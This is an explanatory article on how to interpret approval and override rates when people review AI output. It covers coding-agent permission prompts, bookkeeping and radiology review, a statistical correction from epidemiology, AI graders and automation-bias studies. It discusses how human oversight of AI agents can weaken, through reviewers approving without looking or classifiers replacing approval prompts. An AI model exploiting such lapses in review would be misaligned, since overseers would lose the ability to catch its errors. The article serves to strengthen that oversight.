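# Model quality or reviewer behaviour: how to read approval and override rates when people review AI output

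## How people review AI output and what the records show

Many organisations use a *review system*, in which an AI model produces an output and a person approves, edits or rejects it before it takes effect. For example, a developer reads an AI agent's code change before it goes into the product, a bookkeeper checks ledger entries that a model proposed from invoices, and a radiologist confirms or dismisses a finding that software marked on a scan. An *item* is one model output given to a reviewer.

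Analysts most often draw two figures from review records. The *approval rate* is the share of reviewed items that reviewers accept unchanged, and the *override rate* is the share that they reject or correct. Both rates depend on the reviewer as well as the model, though managers, vendors and regulators tend to read them as measures of the model. The approval rate can rise because the model makes fewer mistakes, because reviewers check less carefully, or because easier work now reaches them, and the log entries look the same in each case.

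### From output to log entry

Most review systems follow similar steps. The model produces an item, and a rule in the software decides whether to send it to a person. If it does, the reviewer sees some version of the item, such as the full text, a summary or a single line of code. The reviewer may then inspect it, for example by opening the source document, running the code or redoing a sum, or may give a verdict without inspecting it. The software then writes a log entry, which records the verdict and its time well but captures inspection poorly, because most inspection happens in the reviewer's head.

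Software teams review AI work mainly through *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. Stripe, a payments company, merges more than 1,300 agent-written pull requests a week after human review, according to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026). On the code-hosting site GitHub, a reviewer chooses one of three verdicts, defined in GitHub's *Pull request reviews*. "Approve" means the change is ready to merge, "request changes" means the author should address the feedback first, and "comment" leaves feedback without approving or requesting changes. Reviewers can also attach remarks to single lines and suggest exact replacements.

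In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) analysed AIDev, a collection of such records. It contains 16,895 reviews by 2,494 people, all of pull requests from five coding agents. Each record includes an identifier for the reviewer, the agent's name, the verdict, the time and some facts about the pull request. No field records the quality of the code, which Yu and colleagues identify as the crucial limitation of their study.

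Coding agents also pause for permission before they run a command or edit a file, and show the user what they are about to do. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, gives a typical prompt with a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command, and four possible answers: yes; yes, and stop asking about commands of that kind; yes, and switch to an automatic mode; or no. On most prompts, the user can attach a note to a plain yes or no.

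Many agent actions never produce an approval prompt. Claude Code runs a built-in set of read-only commands, such as listing files or searching text, without asking. A user who picks "don't ask again" for a shell command saves a rule that lets matching commands in that project run unprompted, including in later sessions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one such rule by hand, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on several of its plans. In that mode, a classifier, an automated check that sorts actions into safe and risky, replaces the user's approval decision. People are therefore prompted about only a selected subset of the agent's actions.

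An organisation can collect users' answers to permission prompts centrally, and Anthropic's *Monitoring usage* explains how to export event logs of tool activity from Claude Code. For Claude Cowork, a related product, Anthropic says that each permission event records the tool, the time, the decision ("accept" or "reject") and its source. The source field shows whether the decision came from the user, a configuration file or an automatic hook. An analyst who counts every "accept" without checking the source will count commands that nobody saw as approved by people.

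In bookkeeping, the model reads an invoice or receipt and proposes an entry: the supplier, the amount, the tax and the account to charge. It can misread the amount, or read it correctly but assign it to the wrong account. *AccountAgent* (2026), which describes an AI accounting system, treats choosing the wrong account as a separate kind of error and compares the model's classifications with answers that auditors have confirmed.

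Work on how people should review such entries has so far mostly proposed designs. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes showing the reviewer each value with the exact part of the document it came from, the model's confidence and the result of any consistency check. The software would then log whether the reviewer confirmed, corrected or escalated the value, along with the time, a reason code and any later correction. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) adds an estimate that the accountant makes independently of the model, so the record contains the accountant's own answer, the model's answer and the conclusion the accountant finally signs. Comparing them shows how far the accountant's answer moved, but judging whether the change was a good one requires a standard of quality from outside the record, as the paper acknowledges.

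### What each metric counts

The usual metrics are all counts of events, or intervals between events, in logs like these.

| Metric | Event or interval it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | A reviewer accepts an item unchanged | "Yes" at a permission prompt |
| Override rate | A reviewer rejects or corrects an item | A bookkeeper changes the account on a proposed entry |
| Change-request rate | A reviewer formally sends an item back | "Request changes" on a pull request |
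| Edit rate | A reviewer alters an item and lets it through | A bookkeeper fixes the tax amount and posts the entry |
| Review time | The interval between an item's arrival and the verdict | Hours from the opening of a pull request to the review |
| Comments per review | A reviewer attaches a remark to the item | A note on one line of code |
| Survival of a correction | A reviewer's change still stands at a later date | The new account code is still there at year end |

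Small differences in definition change approval and override rates a great deal. If a reviewer has only two verdicts, the override rate is one minus the approval rate. GitHub has a third verdict, comment, so one rate no longer determines the other. Yu and colleagues followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests. In the first tenth of their reviews, 27.9% of verdicts were approvals, 11.2% were requests for changes, and the remaining 61% or so were comments. The override rate in that sample is 11% if comments don't count as objections and 72% if they do.

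The approval rate also depends on whether researchers count reviews or final outcomes. Yu and colleagues compute the share of reviews that approve, and one pull request can receive several reviews. If a reviewer sends a change back twice and then accepts it, they count two objections and one approval, while a count of final outcomes would include only the approval.

Review time can be misleading in a similar way. Yu and colleagues measure it from when the pull request is opened to when the review is submitted, so a pull request that waited overnight and took one minute to read counts as a long review. A permission prompt appears on the user's screen while the agent waits, so the response time is closer to the time spent reviewing, though the user may have been away for part of it.

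People usually want to know the *error rate*, which none of these metrics measures. It is the share of items that are wrong by a standard independent of the reviewer, such as an auditor's finding for a ledger entry or, for code, a test that the reviewer did not write. Two other rates describe the reviewer. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong items that the reviewer rejects or corrects, and the *false-rejection rate* is the share of correct items that the reviewer rejects or changes. A wrong item that the reviewer approves is an *escaped error*.

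Suppose a bookkeeper reviews 200 proposed entries, of which 20 are wrong. She corrects 12 of the wrong entries, misses the other eight, which go into the books, and mistakenly changes nine of the right ones. The error rate is 10%, the catch rate 60% and the false-rejection rate 5%. Her log records 21 overrides in 200 entries, or 10.5%. This is close to the true error rate only because her nine needless changes roughly offset the eight errors she missed.

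Most logs record only the reviewer's verdict, so to fill in such a breakdown, somebody has to establish afterwards which entries were wrong. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* includes this step in its evaluation and separates machine errors the reviewer corrected, machine errors the reviewer accepted, correct output the reviewer needlessly changed, and ambiguous cases that were escalated for a ruling.

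### What people decide with the figures

One use of approval rates is choosing between tools. Software managers adopted "acceptance rate", the approval rate for code suggestions, largely because it was easy to collect. In LeadDev's *The rise – and looming fall – of acceptance rate* (2025), Sabrina Farmer, chief technology officer of GitLab, described it as the one measure that let buyers compare rival assistants on the same basis. She also said acceptance was only the point at which code entered the code base, and she wanted to track what happened to it afterwards. Other measures in the article include how long AI-written code stays in the code base, which is the equivalent, for accepted items, of how long a correction survives. Laura Tacho of the developer-analytics firm DX thought acceptance rate had served its purpose once it was clear that developers found the assistants useful at all,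 and she advised strongly against treating it as a key signal of productivity.

Organisations also use review records to decide how much an agent may do unsupervised. *Guarded Commits* (2026) describes a design for workflows that pause for human approval and log the differences between what the system proposed and what people approved or edited. A policy can use that log to reduce human review, and recurring corrections can become automatic checks. The paper warns that disagreement is "a proxy for review outcome, not a measure of correctness."

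*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that from August to December 2025, human interventions per Claude Code session among Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic took this as one sign that models could handle more autonomy than users give them. The rise in the success rate makes that reading much more plausible than the fall in interventions would alone.

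Users approved 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic, in its case for auto mode, took this as a sign that many people were approving them without looking. A high approval rate can therefore be used to argue for giving an agent more freedom either because the agent rarely makes mistakes or because reviewers rarely check its work. Anthropic had test results to support its interpretation, but the approval rate alone is consistent with both.

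Regulators and auditors look to review records for evidence that human oversight is real. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as the default safeguard in US public-sector AI rules, from the White House's policy framework to state legislation. Spatola worries that policymakers will mistake the presence of a person for the exercise of judgement. In a working draft for financial firms, Hsu and colleagues propose using approval logs to help sort agents into tiers of autonomy. A firm may claim the tier in which a person approves every material action only if the log shows that reviewers take time, sometimes edit and sometimes reject. If the log shows reflexive acceptance, the agent belongs in the next tier up, regardless of the software's approval settings. Agents in that tier handle whole tasks and ask for help only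 when uncertain or when a defined hazard arises.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to the tendency to over-rely on its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National Law Review, July 2026). The earlier date covers uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and the later one covers AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices.

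Article 14 sets no minimum override rate. A log with some overrides is evidence that reviewers could overrule the system and sometimes did, which is part of what the article requires. It is much weaker evidence that they overruled it when they should have. A team that wants to show off its model would also like few overrides, while a compliance officer at the same firm may be relieved to find some.

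### From rising approval to a better model

Much of this depends on inferring from a rise in approval that the model improved. That inference holds if five things stayed the same between the earlier and later periods, assuming that reviewers reject wrong items more often than correct ones and that the rise isn't due to chance variation in a small sample.

1. The items were of the same kind. This fails if the *case mix*, the composition of the items that reach review by difficulty and type, shifts towards easy work, for instance because a team starts handing the agent simpler tasks.
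2. The same people reviewed them. If a strict reviewer leaves and a lenient one takes over the queue, the overall rate rises although neither has changed their habits.
3. The reviewers held to the same standard. Someone who used to send back clumsy but working code may decide that it is no longer worth the argument.
4. They inspected the items as closely as before. After months of uneventful approvals, a bookkeeper may stop opening the invoice and just glance at the total.
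5. The interface and the incentives did not change. A redesign might make "approve" the preselected button, or a manager might start ranking staff by how much AI output they accept.

An ordinary log helps with only some of these premises. Reviewer identifiers let an analyst check the second directly, and facts such as the size of a pull request are relevant to the first. A dated list of software releases and management policies would help with the fifth, if one existed. Logs usually don't record the reviewer's standard or how closely they inspected the output, so an analyst has to infer these from traces such as comments and review time, or test for them.

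## Why one override rate cannot separate model errors from missed errors

Every override is either a caught error or a needless change to a correct item. Write R for the override rate, e for the error rate, s for the catch rate and f for the false-rejection rate. A share e of the reviewed items is wrong, and the reviewer overrides a share s of those, which contributes e·s. The other items, a share 1 − e, are correct, and the reviewer overrides a share f of those, which contributes (1 − e)·f. Together:

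R = e·s + (1 − e)·f

For the bookkeeper with 200 entries, this gives 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.105, the 10.5% in her log.

The equation holds exactly for any batch of items with two possible verdicts. But the log contains only R, and one equation can't determine three unknowns. Even a million entries, enough to estimate R to within a tenth of a percentage point, wouldn't determine e, s or f. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if enough data of the available kind would determine it uniquely, and the error rate is not identifiable from R alone.

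### One fall in overrides, several explanations

Suppose a team reviews 1,000 items a month. At first the error rate is 20%, the catch rate is 80% and the false-rejection rate is 5%. The reviewers catch 160 of the 200 wrong items, miss the other 40, and change 40 of the 800 correct ones, so the override rate R is 20%. Some months later, R has fallen to 12%.

The 88% approval rate is consistent with either a better model or a lower catch rate. If only the model changed, its error rate has fallen to 9.3% and reviewers miss about 19 errors, half as many as before. If only the catch rate changed, it has halved to 40% and reviewers miss 120 errors, three times as many as before.

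| Per 1,000 items | At first | Later: only the model changed | Later: only the catch rate changed | Later: both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate (e) | 20% | 9.3% | 20% | 14% |
| Catch rate (s) | 80% | 80% | 40% | 55% |
| False-rejection rate (f) | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong items caught | 160 | 75 | 80 | 77 |
| Correct items changed | 40 | 45 | 40 | 43 |
| Override rate (R) | 20% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
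| Escaped errors | 40 | 19 | 120 | 63 |

In the last column, the model has improved, but reviewers catch a so much smaller share of its errors that more escape than before. An R of 12% could also mean that the model got worse. An error rate of 30% with a catch rate of about 28% gives the same R, and 215 errors escape.

The equation does rule a few things out. Fewer needless rejections can't explain the whole fall, because with e and s unchanged, R would still be 16% even if reviewers never rejected a correct item. As long as reviewers reject a larger share of wrong items than of correct ones, R must lie between f and s, so an R of 12% means that f is at most 12% and s is at least 12%. If the team is confident that f is still 5%, the fall is good news, in the sense that reviewers miss no more than 40 errors, only if the model's error rate has dropped by more than two fifths, to about 11.6%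 or lower.

A high override rate is no easier to interpret. A reviewer who rejects one item in five at random has an override rate of 20% and lets four in five errors through. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends reading individual cases alongside the rates when checking human oversight, since a high correction rate doesn't necessarily mean the oversight is good.

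### Solving for the error rate

If the team knows s and f, it can rearrange the equation:

e = (R − f) / (s − f)

If reviewers override 12% of all outputs (R) and 5% of correct ones (f), the model's error rate is 9.3% if they catch 80% of its errors (s), but 20% if they catch 40%. Organisations can measure s and f by planting items of known quality in the queue. Statistical methods can also estimate them without known answers.

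The formula comes from epidemiology, where Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). A screening test misses some sick people and flags some healthy ones, so the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who are ill. In a review system, the item corresponds to the patient, an error to the disease, and an override to a positive result. Epidemiologists call s the test's sensitivity and 1 − f its specificity.

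*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from East Africa. Of 225 pregnant women who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. In a separate validation study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and wrongly flagged one of 32 uninfected people. Correcting for these error rates lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. By the paper's formula, about four fifths of the variance comes from having only 32 uninfected people in the validation study.

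When a model is usually right, most of the outputs reviewed are correct, so a small mistake about f changes the estimated error rate a lot, as it does in testing for a rare condition. With an override rate R of 12% and a catch rate s of 80%, an f of 2% implies an error rate of 12.8%, while an f of 8% implies 5.6%. An f above 12% gives a negative error rate. Apart from chance variation, a negative result means that the assumed s and f can't both be right for this batch. It can also come from having too few test cases. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity of an AI grader on a film catalogue was based on three examples, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

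### Why the estimate becomes unstable

The gap s − f measures how well the reviewer tells wrong items from correct ones. If s equals f, R equals f whatever the error rate is, and the formula divides by zero. When s is close to f, small mistakes in the inputs cause large mistakes in the estimate. With s at 80% and f at 5%, misstating R by one point moves the estimated error rate by 1.3 points. With s at 15% and f still at 5%, it moves the estimate by ten points. So although a team would most want the correction when reviewers have nearly stopped checking, it is least useful then.

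A reviewer who approves everything is the extreme case. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated grader that flagged nothing in a batch of work by AI transaction agents, although human review confirmed 23 defects. The correction returned zero or less because it had no flags to adjust.

Uncertainty in s and f also carries over into the estimate. Suppose the team has n logged items and has tested its reviewers on w wrong items and c correct ones. If the three samples are independent, the variance of the estimated error rate is approximately

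(A + B + C) / (s − f)²

where A = R(1 − R)/n is the uncertainty in the override rate, B = e²·s(1 − s)/w is the uncertainty in the catch rate, and C = (1 − e)²·f(1 − f)/c is the uncertainty in the false-rejection rate. A longer log shrinks only A.

Suppose the team tests its reviewers on 100 wrong and 100 correct items and finds an s of 80% and an f of 5%. With 1,000 logged items and an R of 12%, the estimated error rate is 9.3%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 15%. If the test had found an s of 40% instead, the estimate would be 20%, with an interval of roughly 7% to 33%. These intervals overlap, so the team might not be able to tell from the corrected error rate whether the model had improved. The reviewer test is much more informative, because the difference between catching 80 errors in 100 and catching 40 is very unlikely to be chance.

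Treating s and f as exact would shrink the first interval to about 7% to 12%, which is far too narrow. In *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) criticised this practice in COVID-19 infection surveys, where researchers often treated the test's accuracy as known.

The team could also use its 200 careful checks on a random sample of the model's output and skip the correction. At an error rate of 9.3%, that gives an interval of about 5% to 13%, narrower than the corrected one. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, found that direct checking is usually more efficient for AI graders too. They had eight models grade one another's answers to a multiple-choice benchmark, and calibrating the grader would take fewer human labels than checking answers directly in only six of the 56 pairings. Claude Sonnet 5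 graded GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, yet calibrating it would take four times as many labels as direct checking. Accuracy can mislead here because a grader that accepts nearly everything is usually right when most answers are correct.

### The correction applied to AI graders

Developers often have one language model grade another's answers, and the share of answers the grader accepts has the same weakness as an approval rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied Rogan and Gladen's correction to Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better response. They treated the users' votes as correct and had GPT-4.1-mini judge the same pairs. In each trial, they used 10% of the pairs to estimate the grader's error rates and the other 90% to test the correction.

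Over 100 random splits, the raw grades gave biased win rates for all six models in the study, and the correction reduced the bias for every one. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. Intervals that wide can show that a model is poor, but they are often too wide to rank two similar models.

The method allows the share of correct answers to differ between the calibration items and the new ones, but the grader's error rates must stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly a comparison can go wrong when they differ. On a set of biology questions, the model Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but raw grades from a third model, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33 points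 behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The grader was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma; the gap between how it graded the two was 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen. With separate error rates for each model, the result was no longer falsely confident, but the interval ran from Gemma being 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

A team takes the same risk if it measures s and f on an old model's output and reuses them after an upgrade. The new model may make fewer mistakes, but the ones that remain may be harder to spot. The catch rate would then fall even though the reviewers work exactly as before. So s depends on the items as well as the reviewer, and a change in s doesn't prove that the reviewer changed.

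Error rates borrowed from other datasets can affect an estimate more than the data do. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) used AI judges to estimate what share of a benchmark's images carry the wrong label. Correcting the same judgements with error rates from four related image sets gave estimates ranging from 42% to 87%, while using error rates measured against human labels gave 48%.

Human labels also contain mistakes. In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, Chew and Williams (2026) have an expert adjudicate a random part of the audit, then use those cases to correct the rest.

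### Splitting a change in the override rate

Suppose the team has measured e, s and f in both periods and got the results in the last column of the table. The error rate fell from 20% to 14%, and the catch rate fell from 80% to 55%. The team wants to report how much of the eight-point fall in R came from the model and how much from the catch rate.

Whether the model or the catch rate appears to be the main cause of the 8-point fall in R depends on which rate is changed first in the calculation. If the error rate is changed first, R falls from 20% to 15.5%, so the model accounts for 4.5 points and the catch rate for the remaining 3.5. If the catch rate is changed first, R falls from 20% to 15%, so the catch rate accounts for 5 points and the model for 3.

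The order matters because the equation multiplies e by s, so a drop in the catch rate removes more overrides when more items are wrong. The two calculations differ by 1.5 points, which is the product of the two changes (6 points × 25 points) and cannot be attributed to either factor alone. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) describes the same problem in studies of income inequality, where a standard method gives the whole joint effect to whichever factor the researcher chooses. *A Mathematical Theory of Ranking* (2026) proves that such a split is independent of the path only when no factor's effect depends on the level of another. The override equation does not meet that condition, since the effects of s and f both depend on e.

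A common remedy is to average over all the possible orders. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa proposed a symmetric split of this kind in 1955 for comparing rates between populations, as *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (2015) recounts. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) uses the averaging method to explain why a lender turned an applicant down. For the override rate, the average works out as follows:

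- part from e = change in e × average of (s − f)
- part from s = change in s × average of e
- part from f = change in f × average of (1 − e)

Each average is over the two periods, and the three parts add up exactly to the change in R. In the example, the model accounts for 3.75 points of the fall, the catch rate for 4.25 and the false-rejection rate for none. Averaging is a fair way to divide the joint effect, but it is a convention. If dated records show that the model changed in March and the catch rate fell in May, the team can calculate the effects in that order instead.

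A split of R can also hide the change in escaped errors, which matters most to the people who depend on the output. A fall in e and a fall in s both lower the override rate, but the fall in e reduces escaped errors while the fall in s increases them. By the same averaging, the rise from 40 escaped errors to 63 consists of about 20 fewer because of the better model and about 43 more because of the lower catch rate.

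### Tasche's benchmark for credit ratings

Banks faced a version of this problem before language models. A statistical model proposes a credit rating for a borrower, and an expert accepts it or overrides it and records the reason. In *Bounds for rating override rates*, Tasche (2012) asked how many overrides a bank should expect. If overrides are corrections, the expected override rate is the share of proposed ratings that are wrong. Tasche treated this share as an upper limit because experts can't identify every wrong rating.

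Nobody knows a borrower's correct rating, so Tasche judged the model's ratings by whether borrowers defaulted over the next year. He classed a grade as "risky" if it is more common among borrowers who default than among those who don't, and as "safe" otherwise. The *natural error rate* is the share of borrowers who default after the model rated them safe or stay solvent after it rated them risky.

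This rate depends on how well the model separates the two groups. Banks measure that with the accuracy ratio, which is 0 for a useless model and 1 for a perfect one. If scores in both groups follow normal distributions with equal variance, then

natural error rate = Φ( −Φ⁻¹((AR + 1)/2) / √2 )

where AR is the accuracy ratio and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An accuracy ratio of 0.5 gives a limit of 31.7%, and a ratio of 0.8 gives 18.2%. In Tasche's more realistic example with 17 grades, a ratio of 0.8 gives 20.4% or 15.4%, depending on how common defaults are.

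If the override rate is above the limit, either the experts are overriding too much or the model is weaker than the bank thought. Tasche regards both as faults to fix. If the rate is below the limit, the experts may be missing errors or the model may be better than expected. He suggests that the bank first confirm, for instance through internal audit, that the experts are following the override procedure.

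The benchmark assumes that the model's default probabilities are right on average, so that experts aren't using overrides to correct a general bias. It also assumes that experts override only when the model puts a borrower on the wrong side of the line between safe and risky, and leave smaller disagreements alone. That line depends on how the bank weighs the cost of lending to a defaulter against the cost of refusing a sound borrower. Tasche acknowledges that the limit is also loose, because nobody could have identified most of the misclassified borrowers in advance with reasonable certainty.

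Even a benchmark equal to the true error rate would mislead the team in the earlier example. At first, the override rate R and the true error rate e are both 20%, because the reviewers miss 40 errors and make 40 needless changes, which cancel out in R. If the model then improves to an error rate of 9.3%, missed errors halve, but the benchmark would raise an alarm because R is 12%. R is higher than e because the reviewers still change 5% of the correct items, and there are now more of those. If the catch rate halves instead, missed errors triple, but there would be no alarm because the benchmark stays at 20% and R falls well below it.

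## How a reviewer's state changes the chance of catching an error

The override equation treats the catch rate s as a single number, but a reviewer has to do two things to catch an error: inspect the item, and notice the error on inspection. If reviewers approve everything they don't inspect, then

s = chance of inspecting a wrong item × chance that the inspection reveals the error

The bookkeeper who corrected 12 of 20 wrong entries may have checked all 20 against the invoices and missed eight mistakes, or checked only 12 and spotted the mistake every time. Her log would look the same in both cases, but training might help in the first and more time in the second. Whether she checks an entry and whether she then spots the mistake both depend on the *reviewer state*, which is anything about the reviewer that can change while the items stay the same, such as attention, fatigue, trust, skill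 and the threshold for objecting.

Skipping inspections also reduces needless changes, since few reviewers change an entry they haven't looked at. Suppose the team whose override rate fell from 20% to 12% inspected every item at first and later inspected a random 60%. Its catch rate would drop from 80% to 48%, its false-rejection rate from 5% to 3%, and its override rate from 20% to 12%, with no change in the model. Out of 1,000 items, the team would miss 104 errors instead of 40.

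The chance of noticing an error also varies from item to item, and the items that trip up the model are often the ones that trip up the reviewer. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, adapts a model of this from research on software reliability:

share of items with an escaped error = average error chance × average miss chance + covariance of the two

Suppose half the items are easy, with an error rate of 2% and a miss rate of 10%, and half are hard, with an error rate of 18% and a miss rate of 50%. Reviewers then miss 46% of the model's errors, leaving a missed error in 4.6% of items, because 90% of the errors are in the hard items. Multiplying the average error rate (10%) by the average miss rate (30%) would give only 3%.

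### Suspicion and the decision to object

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, separates noticing something odd from deciding to object. It assumes that inspecting an item leaves the reviewer with some amount of suspicion, which varies from item to item. For correct items, suspicion follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For wrong items, the distribution has the same shape and spread, but its mean is d′ ("d-prime"). The larger d′ is, the better the reviewer tells wrong items from correct ones. Psychologists call d′ sensitivity, but epidemiologists use that word for s.

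The reviewer objects when suspicion exceeds a threshold c, the *criterion*. With Φ again as the cumulative normal distribution,

s = Φ(d′ − c) and f = Φ(−c)

A reviewer who lowers the criterion catches more errors and also changes more correct items.

An ideal observer knows the error rate and sets the criterion to keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible. If a missed error and a needless change cost the same, that means objecting whenever the item is more likely wrong than right, which puts the criterion at

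c = d′/2 + ln((1 − e)/e) / d′

The second term is zero when half the items are wrong. It grows as errors become rarer, because a given amount of suspicion is then more likely to be a false alarm. For a reviewer with a d′ of 2, the formulas give these results:

| Error rate (e) | Catch rate (s) | False-rejection rate (f) | Override rate (R) | Escaped errors per 1,000 items | Needless changes per 1,000 items |
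|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% | 50% | 79 | 79 |
| 20% | 62% | 4.5% | 16% | 76 | 36 |
| 10% | 46% | 1.8% | 6.2% | 54 | 16 |
| 5% | 32% | 0.7% | 2.2% | 34 | 6 |

The catch rate falls from 84% to 32% even though the reviewer is equally skilled in every row and isn't being negligent. If the reviewer kept the first row's criterion when only 5% of items were wrong, they would miss just eight errors but needlessly change 151 correct items. Keeping the catch rate at 84% would make sense only if a missed error did 19 times as much harm as a needless change. A missed security flaw in payment software may well do more harm than that.

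So a better model can itself lower the catch rate, and it can be true both that the model improved and that reviewers catch less. If the error rate halves from 20% to 10%, escaped errors fall only from 76 to 54, while the override rate falls by more than half, from 16% to 6.2%. A team that put the new override rate into the Rogan-Gladen formula with the old s and f would estimate an error rate of about 3%, less than a third of the true 10%.

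Real reviewers don't know the error rate and have to guess it, mostly from the errors they notice. At an error rate of 5%, the ideal observer objects to only 2.2% of items. A reviewer who took that 2.2% for the error rate and reset the criterion to match would catch fewer than 20% of errors, object even less often, and think even more highly of the model.

Measuring f as well as s helps explain why a catch rate fell. The earlier team had an s of 80% and an f of 5%, which corresponds to a d′ of about 2.5. If its catch rate halves to 40% because reviewers have raised their criterion, f should drop to about 0.3%. If the catch rate halves because they skip half the inspections, f should drop to 2.5%. If f is still 5%, d′ has fallen to about 1.4, meaning the reviewers have become worse at telling wrong items from correct ones. Distinguishing an f of 0.3% from one of 2.5% takes several hundred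 items known to be correct.

### Rare targets in search experiments

Psychologists have studied the effect of rarity mainly through visual search, in which people look at an image and report whether it contains a target. When Wolfe and colleagues (2005) cut the share of images with a target from 50% to 1% in an artificial baggage-screening task, the miss rate rose fourfold (*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*). Untrained observers can miss 40% or more of targets when 10% of images or fewer contain one (*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*). *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists later studies that found the effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and in drivers watching for road hazards.

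People are more likely to miss a kind of target when it is rare, even if other kinds are common. In an experiment in *How did I miss that?*, 12 people searched both for specific objects and for any member of a category. They missed 23% of the category targets when the two kinds were equally common, and 37.5% when category targets were rarer. By analogy, a code reviewer who sees plenty of style problems might still overlook the occasional security hole.

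Researchers disagree about the cause. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including slower responses and two people searching together. Only bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback raised the catch rate. False alarms rose too, which fits a lower criterion for reporting a target rather than better discrimination. The effects of rewards fit the same account, since rewards change how much a miss matters. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards helped people find rare targets, though rarity affected performance more than reward did.

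Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* that wandering attention explains most misses of rare targets. They measured how often 60 people's minds wandered while they searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. In the two-step account, such a miss is a failure of inspection, even though the person was looking at the image. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* argues that, in moving displays, people set a higher bar for treating something as a target when targets are rare, and don't simply stop looking too soon. The low prevalence effect is well established and may have more than one cause.

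The size of this effect in the review of AI output is less certain. A bookkeeper comparing a total with an invoice knows where to look, unlike someone searching a suitcase. The argument about the criterion applies to any judgement under uncertainty, but the miss rates from baggage images don't carry over to ledgers or code. Those rates also don't include the separate decline in catches over a long session.

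### Trials with deliberately wrong advice

A reviewer usually sees the model's answer before forming her own, and that can change what she notices. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* says aviation researchers described it first, and recounts a mammography study in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists simulated AI ratings, some of them wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of scans correctly when the AI rating was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

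A simulation by Biro and colleagues comes closest to an ordinary review system. Twenty primary care physicians checked AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the drafts contained errors. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. For each error, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to address it adequately, which implies a catch rate of 25% to 35%. Some physicians therefore edited a draft but left the error in, which a log would count as an override.

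In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) registered a trial with physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. The 44 participants diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of them, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average scores of 73.3% in that group and 84.9% in the group with error-free advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors lowered scores only on the three altered cases, the difference on those cases was about twice as large.

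This trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may be the benefit of good advice and not the harm of bad advice. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) included a baseline without AI. Its 259 hospital clinicians first chose treatments in three written patient cases without AI, then in six with it. For the conditions the model tended to get wrong, treatment accuracy was 62% without AI and 50% when clinicians saw the wrong predictions. In another group, the software withheld those predictions and displayed a message that the model deferred to the clinician. This prevented part of the drop in accuracy, but clinicians left more conditions untreated than they did without AI.

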